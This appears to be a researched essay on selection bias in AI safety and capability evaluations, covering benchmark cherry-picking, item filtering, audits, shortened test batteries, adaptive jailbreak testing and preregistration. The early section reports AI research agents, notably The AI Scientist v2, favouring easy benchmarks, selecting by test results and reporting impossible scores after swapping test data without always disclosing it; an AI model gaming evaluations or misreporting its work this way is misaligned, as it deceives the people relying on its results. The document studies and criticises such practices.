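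In the first experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 benchmarks. The benchmarks fell into five levels of difficulty, but had meaningless names and appeared in random order. In some runs, Luo and colleagues also gave the systems an invented "best previous score" for each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest level when it had these scores and 18.0% when it did not. Choosing at random would give 20%. Only 350 of the 1,000 research plans it wrote with the scores named any of the benchmarks, so the 47.1% figure describes about a third of those plans.

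Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks. In 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. That is a poor way to choose, but the order was random, so it does not make the tests easier on average.

The experiment shows that a developer who picks safety benchmarks on which earlier models scored well can expect a high score without first looking at its own model's results. It did not test whether the two systems drop benchmarks on which they do badly, because both chose before they had any results of their own.

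In a second experiment, on selection by results, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They asked each system to choose one to take forward. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate that was worst on the other data had the best test score, and asked again. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores and make the same choices.

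Both systems chose the candidate with the best training and validation results less often after the reversal. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. It never chose the worst candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49.0% of the time after. Agent Laboratory shifted less, choosing the best candidate 78.5% of the time before and 43.5% after. The significance tests treat the 200 choices in each condition as independent, although they come from only 20 projects, but the shift for The AI Scientist v2 is too large for this to matter much.

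In this experiment, the test items were fixed and the selection was among research results, which resembles choosing the best of several models. Luo and colleagues measured how often this selection happened, not how many points it added to the reported scores.

Another experiment did produce inflated scores. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, which limited the expected score of any valid method to 80% or 70%. In three of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%, and in a fourth it reported 97.48%. In these runs it had tested its methods on part of the data or on new data it generated, rather than using the answers, and the resulting papers did not always disclose this. Replacing the items raised the scores 20 to 30 points above the ceiling. There is no evidence that the system did so because of its earlier results, and Luo and colleagues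 think its internal feedback favoured quick ways to reach a high score.

A reader of the finished papers would have had little chance of spotting such problems. Luo and colleagues used another language model to detect four kinds of flaw in a set of projects, half of which were flawed. With the paper alone, it was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. For selection by test results, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.0%.

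### Benchmarks that laboratories report and ones they don't

The main evidence against a large effect comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) try to place many models and capability benchmarks on a single scale. In an appendix, they use the scale to check whether models do better on benchmarks that AI laboratories report than on others. Google DeepMind, one of the laboratories involved, funded the work.

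Their method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues took nine benchmarks that at least one of eight laboratories had reported and ten that none had, all from 2024 or later, and estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, or two to three months of progress at the usual rate. They then split the benchmarks into two groups at random many times to see how large a difference would arise by chance. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used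 to fix the scale. They conclude that the results provide no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically.

With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Ho and colleagues don't report how large a difference the test could detect, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A difference of 0.12 units with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.10 units if the test was two-sided and 0.16 if it was one-sided. If the true difference were 0.12, the result would be significant only about one time in five. The true difference would have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to nine months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a score near 50%, that is 7 to 10 percentage points.

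The test is also weaker because a benchmark that one laboratory reports counts as reported for every laboratory's models. A laboratory may report a benchmark because its own model does well on it, but other laboratories' models may do badly on it. The effects of selective reporting by several laboratories could therefore largely cancel out.

The formula also cannot detect tuning to the reported benchmarks if every model gains the same amount from it. Adding a constant to *C* has the same effect on the score as subtracting it from *D*, so the method would yield a low difficulty for those benchmarks and no difference in capability. The result is modest evidence against large, uneven gains on reported capability benchmarks, and it provides very little evidence about safety tests.

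At least one developer has also been accused of selective reporting. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team used different models for different benchmarks, which is selection among models, but he gave no figures for how much this raised the scores.

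### No direct measurement for a safety battery

A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that builds a safety battery from items a model passed and then compares the model's scores on that battery and on fresh items. An earlier or unpublished study may exist.

Some researchers already collect much of the data that such a study would need. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates how likely GPT-4o mini is to refuse each of 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. It starts from the assumption, expressed as a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, that the model nearly always refuses some prompts and nearly always answers others. Under this assumption, the model would refuse 50% of new prompts but 75% of prompts it had already refused once. The real figures for GPT-4o mini could be quite different.

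A direct study would take few resources. An evaluator could split a large random sample of harmful requests in two, run the first half, rerun only the requests the model refused, and run the second half once. The rerun would show how much of the inflation is luck, and the second half would give the fresh pass rate. But this would cover only the case in which an evaluator drops every failure, and none of these studies measured what share of failures, or of passes, developers drop in practice. Measuring that would require the original candidate pools and the record of what was removed, which developers rarely publish.

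## When is it legitimate to choose items by a model's results?

Evaluators can have good reasons to choose items by a model's results, such as detecting regressions, repairing a faulty test or saving money. The resulting battery may serve that purpose well, but it is a mistake to treat its pass rate as an estimate of how the model would do on new items.

### Tests that a system already passes

A *regression suite* is a set of tests that a system already passes, which developers rerun to check whether a change has broken something. The name is unrelated to regression analysis. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, distinguishes these suites from capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate so that developers have something to improve. Once an agent passes most of a capability test, its tasks can "graduate" to the regression suite, where the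 pass rate should be close to 100%. Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs separate suites for the two purposes.

Selecting passed items makes sense here because an item that the model already fails cannot reveal new breakage. But one pass is a weak basis for graduation, because by the filtering formula, items that passed once may pass only 82% or 90% of the time on the next run. Suppose the suite instead has 160 items from the split pool that each passed ten runs. An unchanged model will pass about 157 of them on a typical run and rarely fewer than 153, so a score of 145 is a real warning. The developer should still rerun the suite after choosing the items and use the new result as the baseline.

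A real drop shows that the model has changed on these items, but its overall safety may not have declined. In the earlier example, the model refuses 160 of 200 harmful requests. Its successor might also refuse 80%, but fail on an unrelated set of requests. It would then refuse about 128 of the 160 requests in the suite, which would look like a serious regression. It would also refuse about 32 of the 40 requests that the old model answered, which the suite leaves out. Keeping those 40 in a second list and running both models on both lists would show that the two are equally safe.

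A steady score can also mislead. If the old model usually complied with requests for copyrighted material, few of those requests will have entered the suite, so the score will barely change if an update makes the model worse at handling them. A pass rate of 99% on a regression suite is good evidence that an update left the old refusals in place. Readers can infer little from it about how often the model refuses harmful requests in general, because the score would be much the same whether the model originally refused 60% of them or 95%.

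### Items that cannot run

Evaluators have to drop some items because they cannot run them. A well-documented example involves SWE-bench Verified, a capability test of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests that it cannot see check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% after leaving out 23 problems whose solutions could not run on the company's infrastructure. OpenAI lists all 23 in a footnote and adds that counting them as failures would lower the score to 52.1%.

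Counting them all as passes would raise it to about 56.7%, so the score on the full set must lie between 52.1% and 56.7%. Any reader can calculate such limits from the number of excluded items. If an evaluator reports a pass rate *r* on *n* of *N* items, the pass rate on all *N* is at least

*r* × *n* / *N*

and at most (*N* − *n*) / *N* higher than that. No assumption about why the items are missing is necessary.

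Developers have excluded different numbers of problems from the same test. In *SWE-bench Verified*, its account of how it runs the test, the research institute Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic later fixed the problems it had excluded and used all 500. Epoch uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems, often because they need network access or their required software versions conflict.

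In the worst case, leaving out 16 problems would change a score by 3.2 percentage points. Epoch expects a far smaller effect. In its example, GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8% without them. Eleven of the 16 had been solved at least once in other people's runs, so they are not simply the hardest problems. The differences between developers were therefore probably small, but a lead of one or two points would be hard to trust if the models were tested on different subsets.

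Excluding broken tasks does not favour the model if the evaluator identifies them without looking at the model's results. Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution, an answer known to be correct, for every task. The evaluator can run each reference solution several times and drop any task where it fails at least once. Checking only the tasks the model failed would find every task that can never run, since those always count as failures. It would miss many unreliable tasks, because a task that breaks half the time stays in the battery if it works during the model's run and the model passes.

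In safety tests, the missing items are more often responses that nobody could score. A judge model may return an error or an answer in the wrong format. Some judges might also refuse to discuss the most harmful responses, in which case the unscored responses would mostly be failures. Suppose a judge scores 190 of 200 responses and passes 152 of them. The reported rate is 80%, but the rate on all 200 could be anything from 76% to 81%. Most of that range is below 80%, so a developer who drops unscored responses without saying so is more likely to overstate the model's safety than understate it.

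### Items with faults

Deleting faulty items fairly is harder, because someone has to look for the faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which the company chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) to be materially flawed.

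In 49 of these problems, the tests required specific details that a correct fix need not have. For example, one problem is to make a program read type hints, but its tests fail unless the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had various faults.

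OpenAI wanted to know whether the best models had stopped improving because of their own limits or because of faults in the benchmark. Auditing the failures was a sensible way to find out. But the 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems in this audit, which did not cover the other 362. Three experts had checked each of the 500 for such faults when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, but that review evidently missed many faults. The 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the full set is flawed, well above Epoch's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

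The same audit would be a poor basis for a corrected score. If a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones, deleting the 82 leaves 369 passes out of 418 and raises the score from 80% to 88.3%. Some of that increase is justified, because the tests had rejected correct fixes. But the audit was one-sided, so it would have missed tests that accept fixes that don't work.

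Passes on flawed problems can also be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI treats as an early sign of contamination. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It did not publish a corrected score.

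An audit can support a corrected score if it covers passes and failures alike. Let *P* be the reported pass rate, *f* the share of passes that are really failures, and *g* the share of failures that are really passes. Then

corrected pass rate = *P* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *P*) × *g*

A one-sided audit measures only *g* and in effect sets *f* to zero. To measure both without reading everything, reviewers can check a random sample of the passes and another of the failures, ideally without knowing which is which, and use the two error rates in the formula.

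Checking only the failures for grading errors is a bigger problem with safety graders than with coding tests, because a safe model fails so rarely that people can read every failure, but nobody reads the many passes. Suppose an automated grader scores 10,000 responses, passes 9,800 and flags 200 as harmful. Reviewers read the 200 and find that 60 were fine, so the developer lowers the reported failure rate from 2% to 1.4%. If the reviewers also read 400 randomly chosen passes and found four harmful responses, that 1% error rate would suggest the grader missed about 98 harmful responses among all the passes. Adding those to the 140 confirmed failures gives a failure rate of about 2.4%, which is higher than the original 2%.

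The estimate is rough because four errors in 400 passes are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.3% to 2.5% among all passes, which puts the overall failure rate between 1.7% and 3.9%. Even if the reviewers had found no errors in those 400, the grader could still have missed about 70 harmful responses, in addition to the 140 confirmed. A simple random sample of 400 from all 10,000 responses would work less well because it would contain only about eight flagged failures.

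People also tend to explain low scores more readily than high ones. The *system card* (a safety document that accompanies a release) for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) contains a small example. On requests for extremist propaganda, o4-mini scored 0.93, and OpenAI noted that this category had only 30 prompts, of which the model had correctly refused 28. The note is accurate, but the caveat about the small sample applies equally to o3 and the earlier model o1, whose perfect scores of 1 in the same category received no comment. A model that fails on 5% of such prompts would still have a one in five chance of refusing all 30.

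Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many runs, the task is usually broken. This rule is useful for coding, where a task can be impossible, but it should not extend to harmful requests, which a model can always refuse. An item that a model fails every time may be the battery's clearest evidence of a weakness in the model. The request could still be harmless or the grader broken, but an evaluator who checks for these problems should also check the items that the model passes every time, since a broken grader can pass everything.

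### Shorter batteries

Running a large battery is expensive, and many of its items add little to a comparison because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails them. Researchers have therefore looked for a few items that predict the score on the full set. They use models' results to choose these items, but they select for accurate prediction rather than for passes. A subset that overstated every model's safety would be as bad a choice as one that understated it.

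The largest study of this kind on safety is by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They ran 192 language models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, which cover harmful requests, harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, and truthfulness. *Item response theory* is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each item together. The chance that a model with ability *θ* passes an item is

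*P* = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

which has the same form as Ho and colleagues' formula for whole benchmarks. Here *b* is the item's difficulty, and the *discrimination* *a* is how sharply the item separates models just below that level of ability from models just above it. The information that an item provides about a model is

*a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. With the same discrimination, an item that a model passes half the time is about 13 times as informative as one it passes 98% of the time. Selecting the most informative items therefore tends to leave out the items that would fill a battery of passed items.

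Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the eight benchmarks measured three partly separate things, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and built a 25-item test for each. They chose the items using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. Compared with random subsets of the same size, the chosen items had an error about 24% lower for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm.

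They also tried *adaptive testing*, in which each model gets different items depending on its answers so far. With ten items, this beat random subsets by 18% to 34% on three of the benchmarks. By 50 items, random subsets did as well or better on five of the eight. An evaluator who can run 50 or 100 items per benchmark may therefore gain little from careful selection. A random subset also has the advantage of being chosen without using any model's results.

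Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found equally mixed results on six safety benchmarks. They measured how well a subset of items ranked ten models not used to choose it. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six adaptively chosen items reached a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, against 0.73 for six random ones. On HarmBench, random items did as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items out of 11,435 were enough for a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive method reached only 0.82 with 3,000.

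The pass rate on a shortened battery must be converted to estimate the full pass rate, because the items are ones on which models disagree. A model that passes 95% of the full benchmark may pass a much smaller share of the 25 selected items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues convert the short result into a full score with an equation fitted to the models they used for selection. Even a correct ranking of models doesn't establish how safe any of them is, because the safest of ten may still be unsafe.

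Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination also tends to overstate how well they discriminate, a form of winner's curse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest estimates in one half, and checked those items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Pulling extreme estimates toward more typical values before choosing items raised these figures to 68% and 76%. With fewer than 192 models, or without that adjustment, much of an item's apparent discrimination could be due to chance.

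It is less clear whether a shortened battery works for new models. The models in the test groups were not used to choose the items, but they were drawn at random from the same collection of 192 models, 36 of which belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. A test model will therefore often have had close relatives among the models used to choose the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the same items will stay informative for future models, and Spagliardi and colleagues write that the item properties belong to the group of models that produced them. A stricter test would choose items using models released before some date and check them on models released afterwards, or leave out all of one developer's models at a time.

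Future models may also behave differently on the discarded items. Both studies drop items on which all the models got the same result. If every model so far has refused a certain request, the short battery won't include it, and no one will notice when a new model complies. The short battery also leaves out requests that every model has complied with, so it no longer measures a weakness they all share. An evaluator can guard against both problems by adding a random sample of the discarded items to each short test, and by occasionally running the full battery to check whether the predictions still hold.

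Results from a single model are not enough to choose items for a shorter battery. If the model passed 160 of 200 items, any subset of 20 passed items and five failed ones reproduces its 80% score exactly. There are millions of such subsets, and the data don't show which of them would match the next model's score on the full battery.

Evaluators can also shorten a battery without using results from the models under test. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, chose whole datasets by features such as size and subject, aiming to preserve the ranking of models on the full collection. One of their methods starts with the dataset least like the average, then repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. On a collection of 112 time-series classification datasets, their best method reached a rank correlation of 0.95 using only five.

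That figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of the many combinations of methods and features that Gusev and Zaytsev compared. Choosing by features also helped on 57 language tasks, but for recommender systems it did little or no better than choosing at random. Gusev and Zaytsev did not study safety benchmarks. For the approach to work there, features such as topic and wording would have to predict which models will fail, and the results for recommender systems show that this can't be assumed.

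### Batteries built from failures

Choosing items that models fail is a good way to find out what needs fixing. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) automates the search. Its system prompts GPT-4 to propose topics for harmful requests, writes ten requests on each topic, and measures how often a model complies. It then gives GPT-4 the results and prompts it for topics that will draw out more harmful answers. After ten rounds of ten topics, it picks the worst topic and writes a larger set of requests about it.

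The final step removes most of the luck. If models complied with 28% of requests on every topic, the worst of 100 topics would still, by chance, have about six or seven harmful answers to its ten requests, but models would comply with only about 28% of new requests on that topic. The remaining effect comes from choosing a topic on which models really do badly. Models gave harmful answers to 38% of the requests in the finished set, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest. Human reviewers agreed that 98.4% of the requests were harmful, so the high failure rate is not due to bad items.

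The 38% shows that serious weaknesses exist, for example when a request is phrased as a question about a past disaster. It is not an estimate of how often models answer harmful requests in general. Li and colleagues also used their system for capability tests, where some rankings changed dramatically. Gemini Pro, which ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests, came 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. But the capability search rewards topics whose results differ from those of existing benchmarks, so it was designed to find such reversals, and they don't show that the usual rankings are wrong.

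Comparisons are most misleading when a developer builds a battery from one model's failures and then uses it to compare that model with others. Suppose an old model and a new one each refuse 80% of harmful requests, and the developer builds a battery from 40 requests in the split pool that the old model answered. The old model scored zero on these by construction and would refuse about 16 of them on a second run. If the new model's failures are unrelated to the old model's, it will refuse about 32 and appear twice as safe, although the two are equally safe. Related models usually share some weaknesses, which narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. Re-running the old model corrects for luck in the first run, but the battery still consists of requests that model is especially likely to answer.

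OpenAI has come to rely on harder test sets, as its system cards show. The card for o3 and o4-mini reports results on a standard set of disallowed requests and a "challenging" one. On the standard set, o3 scored at least 0.98 in all 13 categories of harmful request. On the challenging set, its overall score was 0.92. The challenging set also showed a difference between models that the standard set did not. For threatening hate speech, o3 and o1 both scored 1 on the standard set, but o3 scored 0.82 and o1 scored 0.91 on the challenging one. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the challenging requests, so readers cannot tell whether the selection put either model at a disadvantage.

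OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that its models scored too high on the standard set for the results to be a useful signal of small improvements, and that it planned to stop publishing those results. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, first appeared in the system card for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Retiring the old set is reasonable for measuring progress, but it could still be used to catch regressions, such as a sudden fall from 99%.

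OpenAI has become more careful in describing the new set. In the cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it called the set more challenging but also "representative of production data", which a reader could take to mean that the failure rate was typical of real use. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI instead describes "challenging examples from production data" and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In the card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it repeats the warning and clearly discloses selection by results, explaining that it built the set around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. Because of this selection, a new model's lead over those existing models may partly reflect how OpenAI chose the cases.

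OpenAI has also tried to convert a score on difficult items into an estimate for normal use. The o3 card includes a test of whether a model gives stereotyped answers depending on whether the user's name is typically male or female. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, showed the most bias on them. OpenAI describes them as about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides each model's result by ten.

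A factor of ten may be right for GPT-4o-mini but too large for other models. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives biased answers to 1% of ordinary prompts and 10% of the chosen ones. Another model might also be biased on 1% of ordinary prompts, but on partly different ones, and so on only 4% of the chosen set. Dividing by ten would put its rate on ordinary prompts at 0.4%, less than half the true rate. To check the factor, OpenAI would need to run each model on a random sample of ordinary prompts, which would estimate the rate directly.

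Failures reported by users also tend to leave out harmful answers that the user wanted. Anthropic suggests starting a battery with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, and argues that turning users' complaints into tests keeps the battery close to actual use. That is probably true for complaints about bookings that went wrong, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud and gets it has no reason to complain. A safety battery built from complaints would therefore contain many needless refusals and few of the harmful answers.

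## How does fixing the battery in advance prevent the bias?

An evaluator who wants to know a model's pass rate on new requests can avoid selection bias by fixing the battery before running the model. Suppose the target population is a log of 50,000 harmful requests that users sent to a chatbot last year, and the evaluator draws 200 of them at random. Every request has the same chance of entering the battery, so over many draws the average pass rate equals the model's pass rate on the whole log. The score from a single draw will usually be off, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high. If the model refuses 80% of the log, the score has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points.

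A formula makes the condition exact. Let *y* be 1 if the model passes an item and 0 if it fails, and let *w* be the item's chance of ending up in the battery. For a large pool, the expected pass rate on the battery is

E[*y*] + Cov(*w*, *y*) / E[*w*]

The second term is the inflation. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *y*), is positive when passed items are more likely to be included than failed ones. In the earlier example, the evaluator keeps every pass and drops half the failures, so *w* is 1 for passes and 0.5 for failures, and the inflation is again 8.9 points. If *w* is the same for every item, the inflation is zero, however hard the items are.

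Choosing the items first stops *w* from depending on the model's results, but *w* can still be related to difficulty. A designer who prefers clear-cut requests will produce an easy battery even without running any model, so the items should also be drawn at random. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the extreme case, where a model's harmful responses all come from kinds of request that the test hardly ever includes. A perfect score then sets no upper limit on how often those responses occur in use.

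Kaur also compared the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Measured by shared wording, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of about 0.18 to one another but less than 0.06 to the real queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with.

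### What the evaluator has to settle first

The plan needs more than a list of items, because each decision the evaluator leaves open allows some selection after the results are in.

| Decision | What remains possible if it is left open |
|---|---|
| Target population | Narrowing it to requests that the model handles well |
| Sampling method | Drawing several samples and using the one with the best score |
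| Number of items | Stopping while the score is high |
| Number of runs and how to combine them | Counting an item as passed if any run passed |
| Scoring rule | Deciding afterwards whether partial compliance is a pass |
| Exclusions and retries | Dropping or re-running only the failures |
| Pass threshold | Setting it just below the score |
| Reporting | Running several batteries and publishing the best |

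In the running example, the model refuses 160 of 200 requests. Suppose it refuses 135 of the 150 requests in English and 25 of the 50 in other languages. If nobody has stated the target population, the evaluator can describe the battery as a test of English requests and report 90% instead of 80%.

Random sampling also leaves the evaluator a choice, because a computer can quickly draw another sample. If a model refuses 80% of the items, an evaluator who draws five samples of 200 and keeps the one with the best score will report about 83% on average. The plan can prevent this by specifying the *seed*, the starting number that determines which items the computer draws.

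The number of items matters most for very safe models. If a model fails 1% of requests, it passes 99 on average before its first failure. An evaluator who stops at that failure and leaves it out can report a perfect score.

If the evaluator runs each item several times, they have to specify in the plan how to combine the runs into one result. Kaur examines the figures that Anthropic published for an older model, Claude 2, which gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If one such response in five was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the failure rate per response could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%. Readers cannot tell where in that range it falls, although this is the rate that users experience.

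Faulty items and lost connections will still occur during the test. The plan can allow for them with rules that apply whether the model passed or failed, such as dropping any task whose reference solution does not work.

Even if the evaluator fixes everything else in advance, leaving out some results can bring back the bias. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it passes at least 85 of 100 new items. A model with a true pass rate of 80% has a 13% chance of passing that many. If the developer runs three such batteries and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 34%.

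### How many items?

The right number depends on the claim. The simplest claim is an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. If a model fails a share *q* of requests, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent fresh items is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately

*q* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 items with no failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%. Kaur's more exact figures are 298 and 2,995. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate at or above the limit would get through the test without a failure at most about 5% of the time.

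A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. For 300 items, the limit rises from 1% to 1.6%, so an evaluator who finds a reason to delete that failure lowers the reported limit by more than a third.

The rule does not hold for items chosen because the model passed them. If an evaluator replaces failures until 300 items pass, the rule gives a limit of 1% even for a model that fails 20% of requests.

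The rule also assumes independent items, while many benchmarks contain groups of prompts written from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the average size of a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are worth about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation weakens a clean result.

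Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more items. Kaur estimates that an evaluator needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

### Harms too rare for a benchmark

Kaur's main question is which safety claims a benchmark of a given size can support. The method compares two hypotheses, that the model's failure rate is *p* and that it is half of *p*. A test of *n* items with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

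((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

With 520 prompts and *p* = 1%, a clean result multiplies the odds by about 0.07, a roughly 14-fold cut. With *p* = 0.1%, it multiplies them by 0.77, so they hardly change. A developer could therefore treat the same clean result as strong evidence about a common harm but almost no evidence about a rare one.

One failure among the 520 weakens the evidence for a low failure rate less than a developer might fear. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, seeing only one failure still cuts the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold, because a model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times on average.

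The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator would need 914 items without a failure for *p* = 1%, 9,203 for 0.1% and 92,096 for 0.01%.

For very rare harms, Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. If *p* is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even passing all of them would not halve the odds, so Kaur concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. That limit is debatable, since language models can now write and score prompts cheaply. But raising it to a million only moves the boundary to 1.4 in a million, and a million prompts from one generator would hardly be independent. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic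 harm is this rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

### A battery of 11,167 frozen cases

In a recent example, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and journalistic work. The team froze 11,167 safety cases before the evaluation and gave the same cases to five models. The cases consist of 3,867 base prompts and 7,300 variants, which disguise a base prompt with a fixed template or an encoding such as Base64. All five models completed every case, both with and without a reasoning mode, so missing responses could not affect the scores.

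In reasoning mode, the developer's model, Thomson-1.0-Large, passed 93.35% of the cases. Qwen3.5-397B, the open model that Chen and colleagues had started from, passed 95.93%. GLM-5.2 also scored slightly higher than Thomson, at 93.62%. Thomson beat GLM-5.2 in four of the seven risk categories, so reporting only those four would have reversed their order.

A plan that freezes the cases should also include the formula for the overall score, because the same cases can give different scores depending on how they are averaged. Thomson's score of 93.35% weights every case equally, so harmful content, with 4,190 cases, counts about nine times as much as political viewpoints, with 450. Averaging the seven category scores instead gives 95.4%.

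It is also unclear what population the cases represent. GLM-5.2 wrote 2,590 of the base prompts, and the other 1,277 came from public datasets. The pass rate is an estimate for prompts like these, which may differ from what lawyers or attackers would send. For most of the public datasets, Chen and colleagues used only a subset. They describe the test without giving a rule for choosing the subsets or saying whether earlier versions of Thomson had already run on these prompts.

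The 11,167 cases provide less information than the same number of independent cases would, because variants of the same prompt will often pass or fail together. If they always did, the cases would provide only as much information as about 2,800 independent ones. A fixed scoring rule can also be consistently wrong. GLM-5.2 was both the judge and one of the five models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check its labels against human judgements.

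### Attacks that adapt to the model

Because Chen and colleagues froze the prompts, they had to leave out adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker reads each refusal and rewrites the request accordingly. These prompts depend on how the model responds, so nobody can write them beforehand. Real attackers can work this way, so a fixed battery may miss the attacks most likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues cite this omission among their reasons for not treating the results as a general safety certification.

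This objection to fixing the prompts is sound, but an evaluator can fix the attack procedure instead. The evaluator would specify in advance a random sample of harmful goals, the attacking model, its instructions, the maximum number of attempts, the stopping rule and the judge. The prompts would then differ between target models, but the evaluator could not choose among them after seeing the results. The score would estimate how often this attacker fails to reach a goal within the allowed number of attempts.

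The plan has to set the number of attempts allowed per goal because this limit can greatly change the result. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker will reach about 5% of the goals with one attempt at each, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. An evaluator who sets the limit afterwards can make the same model look very safe or almost defenceless.

Adaptive attacks also require counting trials differently. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Each new trial needs a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from earlier trials. By the rule of three, 30 such trials without a success show only that the attack works less than about 10% of the time.

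A failed attack is informative only if it would have worked on an unsafe model. Kaur recommends testing the procedure on a reference model known to have the weakness. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the attack succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attack doesn't change those odds.

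### Preregistration and reporting standards

*Preregistration* means publishing the plan or depositing it with an outside party before the results are in. It is well established in the social sciences, and Kaur recommends it for safety tests. The registered plan would include the categories of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision.

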